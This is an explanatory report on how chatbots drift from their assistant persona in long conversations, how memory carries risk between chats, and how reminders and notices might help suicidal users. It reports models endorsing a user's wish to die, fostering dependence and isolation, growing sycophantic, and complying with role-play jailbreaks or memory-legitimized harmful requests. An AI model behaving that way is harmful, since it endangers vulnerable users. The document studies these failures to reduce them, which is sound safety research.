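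To check that v did not depend on an arbitrary choice of roles, the researchers separately analyzed the main way in which the role vectors differ from one another. They found a similar direction in all three models, with a similarity to v above 0.71 in the middle layer of each (1 would be identical). The roles also fell in much the same order along this direction in each model.

### Which conversations caused drift

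Next, Lu and colleagues had three stronger models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The tested models stayed near the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user. Users led the models to drift by disclosing something painful or pressing them to describe their own experience. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models in character.

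The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written rather than on its own previous position, which complicates the idea of a slow slide. Therapy-like conversations may drift because people disclose more as they go on, making later messages harder to handle. The researchers didn't test this by sending the same painful message at turn 2 and at turn 15.

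The result also means drift can be reversed. In one conversation where Qwen had taken on the role of a criminal, a series of ordinary how-to questions moved it back toward the assistant character until it refused a harmful request about half the time. Tomas's chat probably moved back and forth too, closer to the assistant character during the job applications and further away whenever he talked about his sister.

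Distance from the assistant character made harmful replies more likely but not certain. The researchers had the models take on a role in one turn, then asked for something harmful in the next. The further a model was from the assistant character on the first turn, the more often it complied on the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Roles at a similar distance, such as an angel and a demon, could still behave very differently. Replies close to the assistant character were rarely harmful.

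In two of the paper's case studies, the model drifted and then responded badly to a user who was or may have been suicidal. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model's early replies were cautious and described it as an assistant, but later ones claimed a special relationship with the user, and its reading on the axis slowly fell. The user wrote that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else. When they eventually wrote that they wanted to leave the world behind, the model endorsed the wish. In the other, Qwen presented itself as the user's permanent companion, supported their withdrawal from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

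In both examples, the model became a confidant well before the dangerous message. But the examples were chosen and the users were artificial, so they can't show how often such a conversation ends this way.

### Activation capping

If drift is a falling reading on an axis, software can stop the reading from falling. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, although in practice it sets a floor. While the model writes, the software changes the activations h in certain layers according to this rule:

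h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading on the axis and τ is the floor. Suppose v has length 1, the floor is 5 and the reading is 3. The smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the software adds 2v to h and the reading rises to 5. If the reading is 7, the smaller value is 0 and nothing changes. The rule changes h only along the axis.

The researchers tested floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of readings from 912,000 samples of the models answering as themselves and in other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. According to the paper, the ordinary assistant's average reply also falls at about this point. The floor therefore keeps a model near its usual position, but it probably also slightly changes many ordinary replies. The method had a useful effect only when applied to several neighboring layers at once, and the best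 settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

With these settings, the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without a cap, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of them working.

The researchers reported no overall loss of performance, and slight gains on some tests, when they tested the models on instruction-following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). The emotional intelligence test is the most relevant to comforting someone, but it is also the smallest and doesn't measure how a model handles a suicidal person.

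The 60% figure comes from attempts to misuse the model, which Tomas isn't trying to do. The evidence for people in distress is the two case studies, which the researchers replayed with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged. Both models still offered emotional support, but they also suggested contact with other people, and Llama treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim these were the best possible replies. A proper test would replay hundreds of conversations with and without the cap and have clinicians grade the results.

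### What is unknown about commercial models

The three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers gave them no system prompt in the drift experiments and left Qwen's reasoning mode off. Computing the axis requires a model's activations, which outsiders can't get for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies could run the experiment themselves, but Lu and colleagues describe using such a method in a real product as an open challenge.

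Outsiders can still study behavior. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models from 10 organizations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one stayed nearly flat. Models that reason before answering did no better as a group. The sessions ran to as many as 1,500 steps, compared with 15 turns in the other study. Coding was one of the topics that kept the smaller models in character, so the results suggest that a very long session can cause drift even when the topic doesn't. The changes were mostly in tone and in how the models presented themselves, and it isn't known whether a model that drifts while fixing code would also drift with someone who is grieving.

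The replay of real logs gives more direct evidence for one commercial model, GPT-5.4. With a longer history, it claimed a personal bond more often and discouraged harm less often. The rapport explanation predicts both changes, but they could also be separate effects of length, because the researchers didn't check whether the replies that claimed a bond were the ones that failed to discourage harm.

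### What a relationship-seeking chatbot does to people

To learn how closeness affects users, researchers have to give different people different chatbots and follow them over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their study, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

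The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that made it more relationship-seeking, meaning that it joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this direction at one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very friendly), chosen at random for each person. They also randomized whether people talked about personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had notes from earlier sessions.

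This design separates changes in the user from changes in the model unusually well. In an ordinary chat, the user's requests can change the model's style. When simulated users demanded a change of tone partway through a conversation, models that got their style from a system prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while models steered through their activations shifted by less than 0.25. The chatbot's friendliness therefore stayed nearly constant for the month, and changes over time came mainly from the people.

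On scales of 0 to 100, people whose chatbot was relationship-seeking to any degree felt about 10 points more understood than people whose chatbot was relationship-avoiding. They were also 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, relied on the chatbot 2.7 points more, and were 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance and self-disclosure. People who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who talked about politics, and their lead in self-disclosure grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth.

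Attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately friendly, at about 0.5 on the researchers' scale, and the friendliest version put people off somewhat. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, closer to the peak than to neutral. Over the month, the friendly chatbot's lead in how engaging people found it shrank from 11 points to 4, but sadness at parting grew. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would fall into this group. For a relationship-seeking chatbot combined with personal conversations, the figure was one in 11.

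After a month, relationship-seeking chatbots had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who had talked about personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), apparently because only the political conversations helped.

These results support half of the worry about Tomas, that people disclose more to a friendlier chatbot and rely on it more. The trial didn't measure whether they sought less help from other people, but their social health didn't change over the month, so there is no sign that they withdrew from friends. The participants were a cross-section of the public who chatted for at most ten minutes a day. The Raines allege that their son's dependence on ChatGPT grew until he was using it for hours a day, and a trial with healthy volunteers can't show what happens at that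 level of use.

### Whether warmth protects

A serious argument for warmth is that more distant assistants would drive away the people who need them. Warmth is part of what clinicians look for in a good reply, and people are unlikely to confide in a chatbot that sounds cold and official. Talking openly about suicidal thoughts can help people. A randomized trial of a chatbot built for therapy, which Moore and colleagues cite, found that it reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety compared with a waiting list. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

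Warmth can help a suicidal person, but only if the model stays truthful, and models tend to become more sycophantic as they become warmer. When Kirk and colleagues moved their model from the coldest setting they tested (−1.5) to the friendliest (+1.5), its score on a sycophancy test rose steadily from 36.9% to 88.6%. They relate this to Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. The trial itself used less extreme settings. The "warmth" also combined several traits, including invented personal experiences, which clinicians would not recommend.

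Other evidence shows that a model can be warm toward users without agreeing with them. In the tests by Aquilina and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was less dismissive of people's feelings than Claude Haiku 4.5, yet both models rarely went along with a delusion, at least over 16 turns. The capped models in the case studies also kept offering emotional support while they pointed users toward other people.

When Lu and colleagues pushed two models that had not yet had assistant training toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, the models described more therapists and consultants, and more friendly, kind and helpful people. The opposite end was theatrical and mystical. The axis is therefore not a scale from warm to cold. A model can drift from the assistant character by becoming more intimate without becoming kinder, and bringing it back needn't make it cold.

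None of these studies varied warmth and agreement separately with suicidal users, so they can't show whether warmth alone keeps people talking and makes them more willing to accept help. Researchers could write four replies to a message like Tomas's, each either warm or neutral in tone and either accepting or questioning his belief. They could then ask people who have lived through suicidal crises which replies they would have answered and which would have led them to call someone.

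At turn 120, a warm reply that questions the belief can draw on what Tomas has said about his sister over two days, which a reply at turn 2 could not. If he has mentioned that she phones him every Sunday, the assistant can bring that up, ask whether it sounds like someone who wants him gone, and then ask directly whether he is thinking about suicide and whether he could call her tonight.

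## How memory carries risk from one conversation to the next

When Tomas opens a new chat five days later to get help with the letter to his sister, the long, affectionate history is gone. The system prompt again makes up a large share of the text, and the model has no earlier praise of its own to continue. So if he wrote again that on some nights he would rather not wake up, he would probably get a careful reply. But he writes about the letter, and the model can connect it with that first evening only if the software has carried something over.

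### What the software saves and where it puts it

ChatGPT has two memory settings. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, one covers details that users have explicitly asked it to remember, such as a name or a dietary need, and the other lets it use information from past chats. OpenAI advises people to save anything they always want ChatGPT to keep in mind, but someone who mentions suicide is unlikely to ask it to save the remark. ChatGPT might do so anyway. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* cites a warning in OpenAI's help pages that sensitive information can end up in memory if users share it.

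For the inner workings, researchers rely largely on outsiders who have reverse-engineered the products. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built a memory system from such accounts, which describe a lasting store of facts about the user, a short list of dated summaries of recent chats, and tools that let the model add or delete entries. Some products extract facts at every turn and others at the end of a chat. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, give ChatGPT as an example of the first and Claude of the second. In the simplest design, the software then places the whole list in the system prompt of each new chat:

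I = S + M + q

Here, I is the text the model receives, S is the developer's standing instructions, M is the saved notes, q is the user's new message, and the plus signs mean joining text. Other designs include only the notes that are close in meaning to the new message.

Information can get lost or change its meaning at each step. Min and colleagues filtered facts before saving them to keep incidental remarks out of long-term memory. A dark remark may seem incidental if the man who made it takes it back by saying he is only tired. Notes also lose their context. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, describes memories as not linked to specific conversations, and the company's *Memory FAQ* warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. If Tomas felt embarrassed and deleted his first chat, his disclosure could disappear while a note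 about his guitar survived.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, calls memory "silently authoritative" when software stores a passing exchange and later reuses it as if it were established knowledge. Placing the notes beside the developer's instructions may give them more authority, as Aquilina and colleagues suspected it did for their summaries.

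### When the danger drops out

A chatbot's memory can put a suicidal user at risk in two opposite ways. A new chat may have no record that he spoke of suicide, or it may carry over the closeness, framing and permissions of earlier chats but not the fact that he was in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz warn of both problems, though they also note that memory can help track a person's progress.

Min and colleagues came closest to studying the first failure over time, but they used simulated users, built from chat histories that 22 people had donated, with a median of 364 chats each. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant based on Google's Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download. Halfway through, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, which the user either never mentioned again or returned to one to three times, depending on the version.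 Three mental health professionals helped define what support the assistant should give, and AI judges scored the sessions.

After a suicidal crisis, the assistant left out expected support in 59% of sessions when the user didn't return to the subject and in 31% when the user did. Its most common failures were not following up and not planning next steps. It seldom gave advice that clinicians would call unproductive (about 2% of sessions across the three kinds of crisis).

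Because every version of the assistant had memory, we can't tell from the 59% figure whether the notes left out the crisis or the model had that information and didn't act on it. Silence may also have been right in some cases, since Min and colleagues say that an unprompted check-in could reduce the risk of relapse but could also be an unwanted reminder.

### When harmless notes excuse a harmful request

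In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the second failure, which they call intent legitimation. It happens when true and harmless notes about a user lead a model to assume a harmless motive and answer a request it should refuse. In one of their examples, notes about a user's hiking trips led the model to treat a dangerous request as an ordinary question about camping. Nobody had tampered with the notes, and the user had not tried to trick the model.

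Their benchmark, PS-Bench, gives a model the same harmful requests with and without memory. The researchers took chat histories for ten fictional people, full of hobbies, work and plans, and ran them through five openly described memory systems. For each request, the system retrieved three notes. An automatic detector then counted a reply as harmful if it accepted the request uncritically and gave details that could help someone do harm. The requests covered eight categories, and these are the results for self-harm:

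| Model | Harmful replies without memory | With memory (range across five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 16.6–21.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.0% | 10.1–19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0% | 5.8–12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.0% | 20.4–39.8% |

The rate of harmful replies rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. Averaged over the eight categories, it rose by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the same model without memory. These percentages depend heavily on the starting rate. The largest increase was DeepSeek-V3.2's, from 9.0% to 30.9%, and the smallest was GPT-4o-mini's, from 23.1% to 26.8%. For self-harm, the starting rates are so low that a few more or fewer harmful replies would change the relative increases a lot, but the increases in percentage points are still large for most models.

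The content of the notes mattered more than the amount. Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as depression, loneliness or money trouble, to some of the histories. Harmful replies increased mainly when the theme matched the request, and for other requests the rate stayed the same or fell. If this holds for depression and self-harm, notes that should make a model more careful would make it less careful. In a further test with requests worded to suit each person, the rate rose most for a fictional woman who had lost people close to her and relied heavily on the assistant, and least for a man whose chats were mostly about daily routine. This compares only two characters, so it's suggestive at best.

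The researchers also examined Qwen3-8B's internal states. Without memory, the states for harmful requests resembled those for other malicious requests. With notes added, they shifted toward the states for harmless requests. This fits the explanation that the model infers a better motive, but it doesn't prove that the shift caused the replies.

To counter this, the software identified notes that might excuse the request, then added a reminder not to use personal information to justify it. This cut harmful replies by 27.4% on average across three memory systems. For self-harm, the rate of harmful replies fell to between 12.9% and 14.4%, slightly below the 16.0% without memory. But the researchers report results only for GPT-4o-mini, the model that memory had harmed least. In one of the three systems, the reminder also noticeably reduced the model's ability to use memories for ordinary questions.

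PS-Bench scores only whether a model complies with a harmful request, so a reply could polish Tomas's letter without asking how he was and still pass.

### When a saved belief becomes a fact

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two other problems. In cross-domain leakage, notes about one part of a person's life improperly shape an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, a saved belief makes the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on both, with failure rates of 4% and 59%, while three models failed every sycophancy test.

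These rates don't apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. They also counted a test as failed if any one of three replies was bad. For the median model, the share of bad replies was therefore between 69% and 97% for sycophancy and between 22% and 53% for leakage, depending on whether its failures cluster on the same tests. Memory did contribute, since disabling it cut sycophancy substantially, and swapping in unrelated notes cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12.

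The sycophancy result is the more worrying one for Tomas. If the software saves "Tomas's sister would have an easier life without him" or even "Tomas feels he is a burden", the model may build on the belief in every later chat, even if he never repeats it. The tests are only loosely comparable to his situation, because 17 of the 200 sycophancy cases concerned health. Those 17 had the lowest average failure rate, at 89%.

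Extracting the notes may itself add to the risk. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that received the old chats in full, and that the extraction step substantially increased the effect. One possible reason is that a short note can keep what the user believed and drop the assistant's objections, while a full transcript would contain both.

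PersistBench also includes 100 tests in which the model needs a saved note to answer well. GPT-4o failed to use all the relevant notes in 53% of these, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o also leaked less than most models (13%), perhaps partly because it used its notes less. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the tests that required memory but all of the sycophancy tests, so a model that recalls a user's beliefs well can still fail to question them.

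### When past reassurance hides present symptoms

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an assistant's memory contains misleading advice. Four of its 36 types of failure concern mental health. The one closest to this report's subject is called risk minimization. The assistant uses remembered reassurance to play down current symptoms, so nobody notices that the person is getting worse. In the paper's example, a user has woken up feeling heavy and unmotivated for about six weeks, and a friend's similar spell passed by itself. The assistant recommends small daily wins and watching for another week or two.

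In Tomas's case, the model accepted on the first evening that he was only tired. The software could easily save this as "Tomas gets low when he is tired", and the model could use that note in a later chat to explain away a worse evening.

The other three types are relying on an old diagnostic label after the symptoms have changed, treating past self-help tips as a substitute for professional care, and carrying advice about being open into public settings where it could hurt the user.

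The researchers mixed accurate and misleading notes and asked related questions over three rounds, saving each reply as a new note. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 67% of cases with these notes and 27% without memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones, and the software saved that feedback too. By the third round, GPT-5's rate of unsafe advice had reached 78% with the feedback, compared with 59% without it. A person annoyed by helpline numbers could have a similar effect on a system that learns from their reactions.

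A safety instruction in the system prompt helped somewhat. Letting the model search the web and correct its own notes helped more, and without the biased feedback, GPT-5's rate in the third round fell from 59% to 22%. These figures cover seven subjects, from food safety to finance, and Xie and colleagues don't give a separate score for mental health in their main results. The test has three questions for each type of failure, so only three concern risk minimization. The researchers planted the misleading notes, so the study shows what bad notes can do but not how often software writes them.

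### Sorting the notes

If the trouble comes from giving the model one undivided list, sorting the list might help. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a classifier group each user's notes under headings such as health, finance and employment, without changing the model or the notes. On PersistBench, the best version, in which the classifier could add its own headings, reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. Failures to use relevant notes also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Sycophancy toward users' saved beliefs barely fell, from 96.5% to about 95%.

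Stricter selection has a larger effect but makes memory much less useful. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only notes that closely resembled the question, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. The models then failed 97% of the tests that required memory, up from 20%, because they no longer received the useful notes.

Protecting Tomas requires a note about his health to influence a request about a letter, which looks like the kind of crossing between subjects that these remedies are meant to prevent. Pulipaka and colleagues don't count relevant crossings as leakage, but the software has to assess relevance before the letter's meaning is clear. A search for notes similar to "help me improve this letter to my sister" would return notes about his sister and miss what he wrote about not waking up. Disclosures of suicidal thoughts probably need a separate rule that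 includes them in the model's context whatever the subject of the request.

Structure might be more useful for deciding what a note records. *MACBT* (2026), which describes software that supports cognitive behavioral therapy, compared a general summary of past sessions with a structured record of the patient's distorted beliefs and the techniques that had helped. The general summary raised the score for continuity from 0.87 to 1.48, while the structured record averaged 2.29 on measures of follow-up across sessions. The summary had lost details that therapists use for planning. In PS-Bench, however, the system that stored more abstract notes caused the smallest increase in harmful replies for four of the five models. Abstract notes give a model less information that could make a harmful request seem justified, but they also omit more of what it would need to recognize danger.

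### Tomas's three chats

None of these benchmarks follows suicidal people over months. PS-Bench tests single replies. PersistBench also tests single replies, except in a small check with longer conversations. MemEvoBench runs for three rounds, and the 60 sessions that Min and colleagues studied are entirely simulated. An invented case can show how the mechanisms might combine, but not how often they do.

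Suppose Tomas's first chat is always the same, with the disclosure at turn 2 and the long, friendly talk afterwards. In the second chat, he asks for help with the letter and jokes that he hates it when the assistant sounds like a leaflet. Two weeks later, in a third chat, he asks for a short note to go with his guitar, which he is giving to a friend's son. People sometimes give away things they love before a suicide attempt, but they also give away guitars because a child wants to learn to play.

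| | No memory | Ordinary memory | Memory with risk recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has | Only the new message | Job search, dog, guitar; later, "dislikes formal advice" | The same, plus a dated note of what he said about not waking up |
| Second chat: the letter | Corrects the commas | Corrects the commas and adds a warm line about the dog | Helps with the letter and asks how he has been since that evening |
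| Third chat: the guitar | Writes a cheerful note | Writes it in the joking tone he likes | Asks about the gift, then asks directly whether he is thinking about suicide |

Without memory, nothing prompts the model to ask questions. Ordinary memory may leave Tomas worse off, because the model still lacks the disclosure but now has a friend's tone and a saved preference that makes it less likely to mention a crisis line. The Raines' lawyers make a more serious allegation, that ChatGPT also had the warning signs.

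The third version is the best of the three, but it could still fail. The model may ignore the note, as GPT-4o often ignored relevant notes in PersistBench. The note may also be out of date. If Tomas has found a job, is sleeping well and really is giving the guitar to a boy who wants to learn, "Tomas is suicidal" would be the kind of old label that Xie and colleagues warn about. In simulations by Min and colleagues, 20% to 26% of the assistant's advice was still meant for an emergency even after users had recovered enough from a suicidal crisis to want longer-term support.

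A better memory note would give the date, the user's own words, how the assistant replied, and anything he has said since that suggests otherwise. OpenAI's safety summaries are similar in aim, although they are temporary. A follow-up question such as "You told me a few weeks ago that some nights were very bad. How are they now?" leaves him room to answer that they are better. If the assistant instead brings up suicide every time he wants help with an email, he may turn memory off, and his next chat will start without any record of what he disclosed.

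## Reminding the model and the user during a long conversation

A saved note might help Tomas in his second chat, but not at turn 120 of the first. His disclosure is still in the text at that point, but the model praises him for thinking that his sister would have an easier life without him. The software could then repeat the model's instructions, a form of re-anchoring, which means restoring the intended behavior during a conversation. It could also show Tomas a notice that he has been chatting for a long time or that he is talking to a program.

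### How the software repeats an instruction

The software reassembles the model's input on every turn, so a developer can add text to it at any point. Pydantic's *system reminders*, the documentation for a tool that programmers use to build AI agents, describes two triggers. One is a fixed interval, such as every third request to the model. The other is a condition, such as a flag from a classifier. The tool adds the reminder to the end of the request and leaves it out of the next one. Pydantic presents this as the fix for "instruction fade", but that is the software maker's claim, not a test result.

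At turn 120, Tomas's chat is about 48,000 tokens long, so a 500-token reminder makes up about 1% of the text, too little to regain much of the model's attention through length alone. If the reminder works, it is probably because it comes right beside the message the model is about to answer, after all the friendly replies the model would otherwise tend to continue.

Adding an instruction at the end of the text also takes the least computation. AI companies store the results of processing the start of a conversation to avoid repeating the work on every turn, a technique called prompt caching. If a company edits the system prompt at the top, it has to process everything again. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a page for developers, describes the top as good for caching but a poor position for some instructions.

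Models also give different weight to text from different sources. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude treats an ordinary user message as coming from the person chatting and a system message as coming from the company that runs the app, and it gives the system message precedence if the two conflict. Tomas, for example, might have complained that the assistant sounded like a leaflet. If a reminder to mention outside support arrived as part of his own message, the assistant would have to weigh it against his complaint, but if it arrived as a system message, the assistant should follow it.

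Twenty copies of a 500-token reminder would add 10,000 tokens to Tomas's chat if they all stayed in the history. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a test version of a system message that the model receives for one turn only. The reminder is then gone, but the model's reply stays in the history. Because models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies, one protective reply could make later ones more protective.

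### How long the effect lasts

Canaverde and colleagues provide the best evidence that a fresh instruction works late in a conversation. The models they tested followed each new rule about form or style well at first, even at turn 41, but not for long. *Drift No More* reports that simple reminders reduced models' departure from what users had asked for. Li and colleagues compared repeating the system prompt with their own method, which strengthens the model's attention to that prompt, and reported that their method compared favorably.

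None of these tests involved self-harm. An instruction to avoid pronouns is also easier to follow than one to notice when a man is describing himself as a burden, because noticing that takes judgment about what he means and not just a check of each word.

The experiments by Aquilina and colleagues are closer to Tomas's situation, because their simulated users did become suicidal. Advice alone had no clear effect, but an assessment of the user's distress made offers of help more likely. If the same holds for reminders in longer conversations, repeating general guidance may achieve little, and a useful reminder would have to include something about the user.

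Even a perfect reminder would leave the risk that builds up over many replies. In the earlier example, a model's failure rate climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over 200 replies, which gives an 87% chance of at least one unsafe reply. If a reminder every 20 turns brought the rate back down to 0.5%, that chance would fall to about 67%, close to the 63% for a model whose rate stays at 0.5%. If the rate climbed five times as fast after each reminder, the chance would be about 76%. These rates are invented, but they show that the benefit depends on how quickly a reminder's effect wears off, and that reminders can't bring the failure rate below the model's best.

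The timing of reminders also matters because most of the decline in Salmani and Lewis's tests happened over the first six replies. A reminder sent only once a conversation is long would come after most of the decline, when the history would already contain many unsafe replies for the model to continue.

Researchers could test a reminder by replaying real conversations to a model with and without it, at several points in each conversation, and having clinicians grade the replies. They would also need to test ordinary long conversations to find out how often the reminder makes the model suspicious or cold with people who are not at risk.

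### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

Anthropic has used a reminder like this in its Claude apps since at least October 2025. In the system prompts it published that month for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic told the model that it "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and that reminders might appear at the end of the person's message. The model was to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Anthropic thus acknowledged erosion in general terms, about two months after OpenAI admitted that its safety training could degrade.

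A year later, the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, still listed the reminder among six kinds of reminder or warning that Anthropic may send when a classifier flags a message or some other condition is met. The other five names refer to images, cyber matters, the system, ethics and intellectual property. None of the six names refers to suicide or mental health, although one of the reminders or warnings could still cover them. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a prompt from November, has the same list.

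The published prompts don't give the text of the long conversation reminder or the conversation length at which it appears. They are also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about rules he could not find in its published prompt. The model replied that separate blocks of instructions follow the published part. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the rules being missing from the published prompt.

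Users have posted what they say is the reminder's text. According to these copies, the model should avoid flattery, examine doubtful claims critically, watch for signs of psychosis or mania, and step out of a role-play if the user seems confused about what is real. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the wording. Four passages match its published October 2025 prompts almost word for word, which makes the copies plausible, but anyone could have taken those passages from there.

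If the copies are accurate, the reminder addresses delusions and flattery far more than suicide. It tells the model not to encourage self-destructive behavior, but it doesn't mention suicidal thoughts or a crisis line. It could still help Tomas, because a model that gives less automatic praise would be less likely to compliment his remark about his sister.

A reminder can only bring the model back to its standing instructions, so their content matters too. The November prompt for Opus 5 tells Claude to put the wellbeing of a person in crisis ahead of the task, since "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". That is good guidance for the letter to Tomas's sister. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 had no such sentence. Both prompts also tell Claude to avoid asking "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a crisis, and to express its concern and offer resources instead. Many clinicians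 would want the assistant to ask Tomas directly whether he is thinking about suicide, but a reminder that worked perfectly would make Claude less likely to ask.

In the system card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives some evidence that the safety instructions in its app's system prompt improve the model's handling of harm. But it tested instructions given at the start of a conversation, so the result can't show that repeating them later adds anything.

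### When the assistant suddenly turns cold

Some people who use Claude for long projects strongly dislike the reminder. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece in a user-experience design magazine, Fitzgerald calls it a failure of design and of respect. He says users could read the reminder in the log of Claude's reasoning and see a friendly collaborator being told to stop praising them and check them for mental illness. He compares this to a restaurant customer overhearing the manager tell the waiter to stop being friendly.

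His other complaint is that the reminder ignores context. It appeared several times while he was writing about it, and he says it treats an expert discussion like any other long conversation. He quotes a user who said that every long chat eventually turned into an argument about the reminders.

Fitzgerald claims that the reminder causes anxiety, self-doubt and psychological harm, especially in people with a history of mental illness. He gives no data for this, and his main case is an unnamed user. His recommendations also conflict, because he wants safety measures to run where users can't observe them but also wants companies to explain them clearly and get users' consent first.

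He has identified a real problem, though. After 120 warm turns, a sudden change of tone could feel like rejection to someone who has just called himself a burden. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. A reminder that tells the model to be less flattering without telling it to stay kind could cause this change at the worst moment. The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to keep a warm tone throughout, and not to go back over its own earlier behavior when it raises a concern about someone's mental health. The second instruction might prevent some of the arguments Fitzgerald describes.

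Users have also complained that Claude tells them to rest at odd times. In the Fortune article *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described this. Some found it thoughtful, and others found it annoying, partly because Claude often got the time wrong. One user said it often happened around 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, replied on X that the behavior was "a bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models.

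The cause of the sleep advice is unknown. One outside expert suggested the model was repeating a common phrase from its training data. Another thought the advice might come from a hidden system prompt, or from the model wrapping up as its context window filled. Nobody has shown a link between the advice and the long conversation reminder, and McAllister's reply addressed the sleep advice, not Fitzgerald's criticism.

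Late in the evening, Tomas wrote that on some nights he would rather not wake up, then said he was only tired. Advice to sleep is harmless to a programmer, but giving it to Tomas could be a poor substitute for asking what he meant. The model would be accepting his explanation and overlooking the danger in what he wrote first.

### Training for long conversations

Developers could instead train the model on long conversations so that it needs no reminder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some support for this. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained a model to retain them and says this model "remained aligned" for longer.

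OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The post is about models that work on tasks by themselves, which have a fairly clear instruction to remember. In a chat with Tomas, no single instruction settles what to write at turn 120. The model has to connect a remark about his sister with something he said the previous evening, and then disagree with him kindly. Training for memory alone might not teach it to do that.

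Suitable training conversations would have to resemble the ones that go wrong, with long friendly stretches and indirect warning signs. They should also include earlier mistakes by the assistant, so that the model learns to recover from them. Some long conversations in which nothing is wrong would be needed too, because otherwise the model might learn to treat length itself as a sign of danger.

Unlike a reminder, training affects the model in every product that uses it. Anthropic's long conversation reminder is part of its own apps, so, like the company's system prompt fix for replies about suicide, it does nothing for people who use Claude through other companies' products. However, a company can change a reminder in an afternoon, while a change in training takes much longer and may have side effects.

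### Notices to the user

A company can also remind the user. OpenAI added break prompts to ChatGPT in early August 2025, about three weeks before the Raines sued. During a long session, a short message suggests that it might be a good time for a break, and the user can dismiss it and carry on. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the prompts appear.

California and New York now require something similar from companion chatbots. California's legislature passed SB 243 in 2025, and New York adopted its law on AI companions the same year. As enacted, they compare as follows:

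| | California, SB 243 | New York's AI companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Who must get repeated notices | Users whom the operator knows to be minors | All users |
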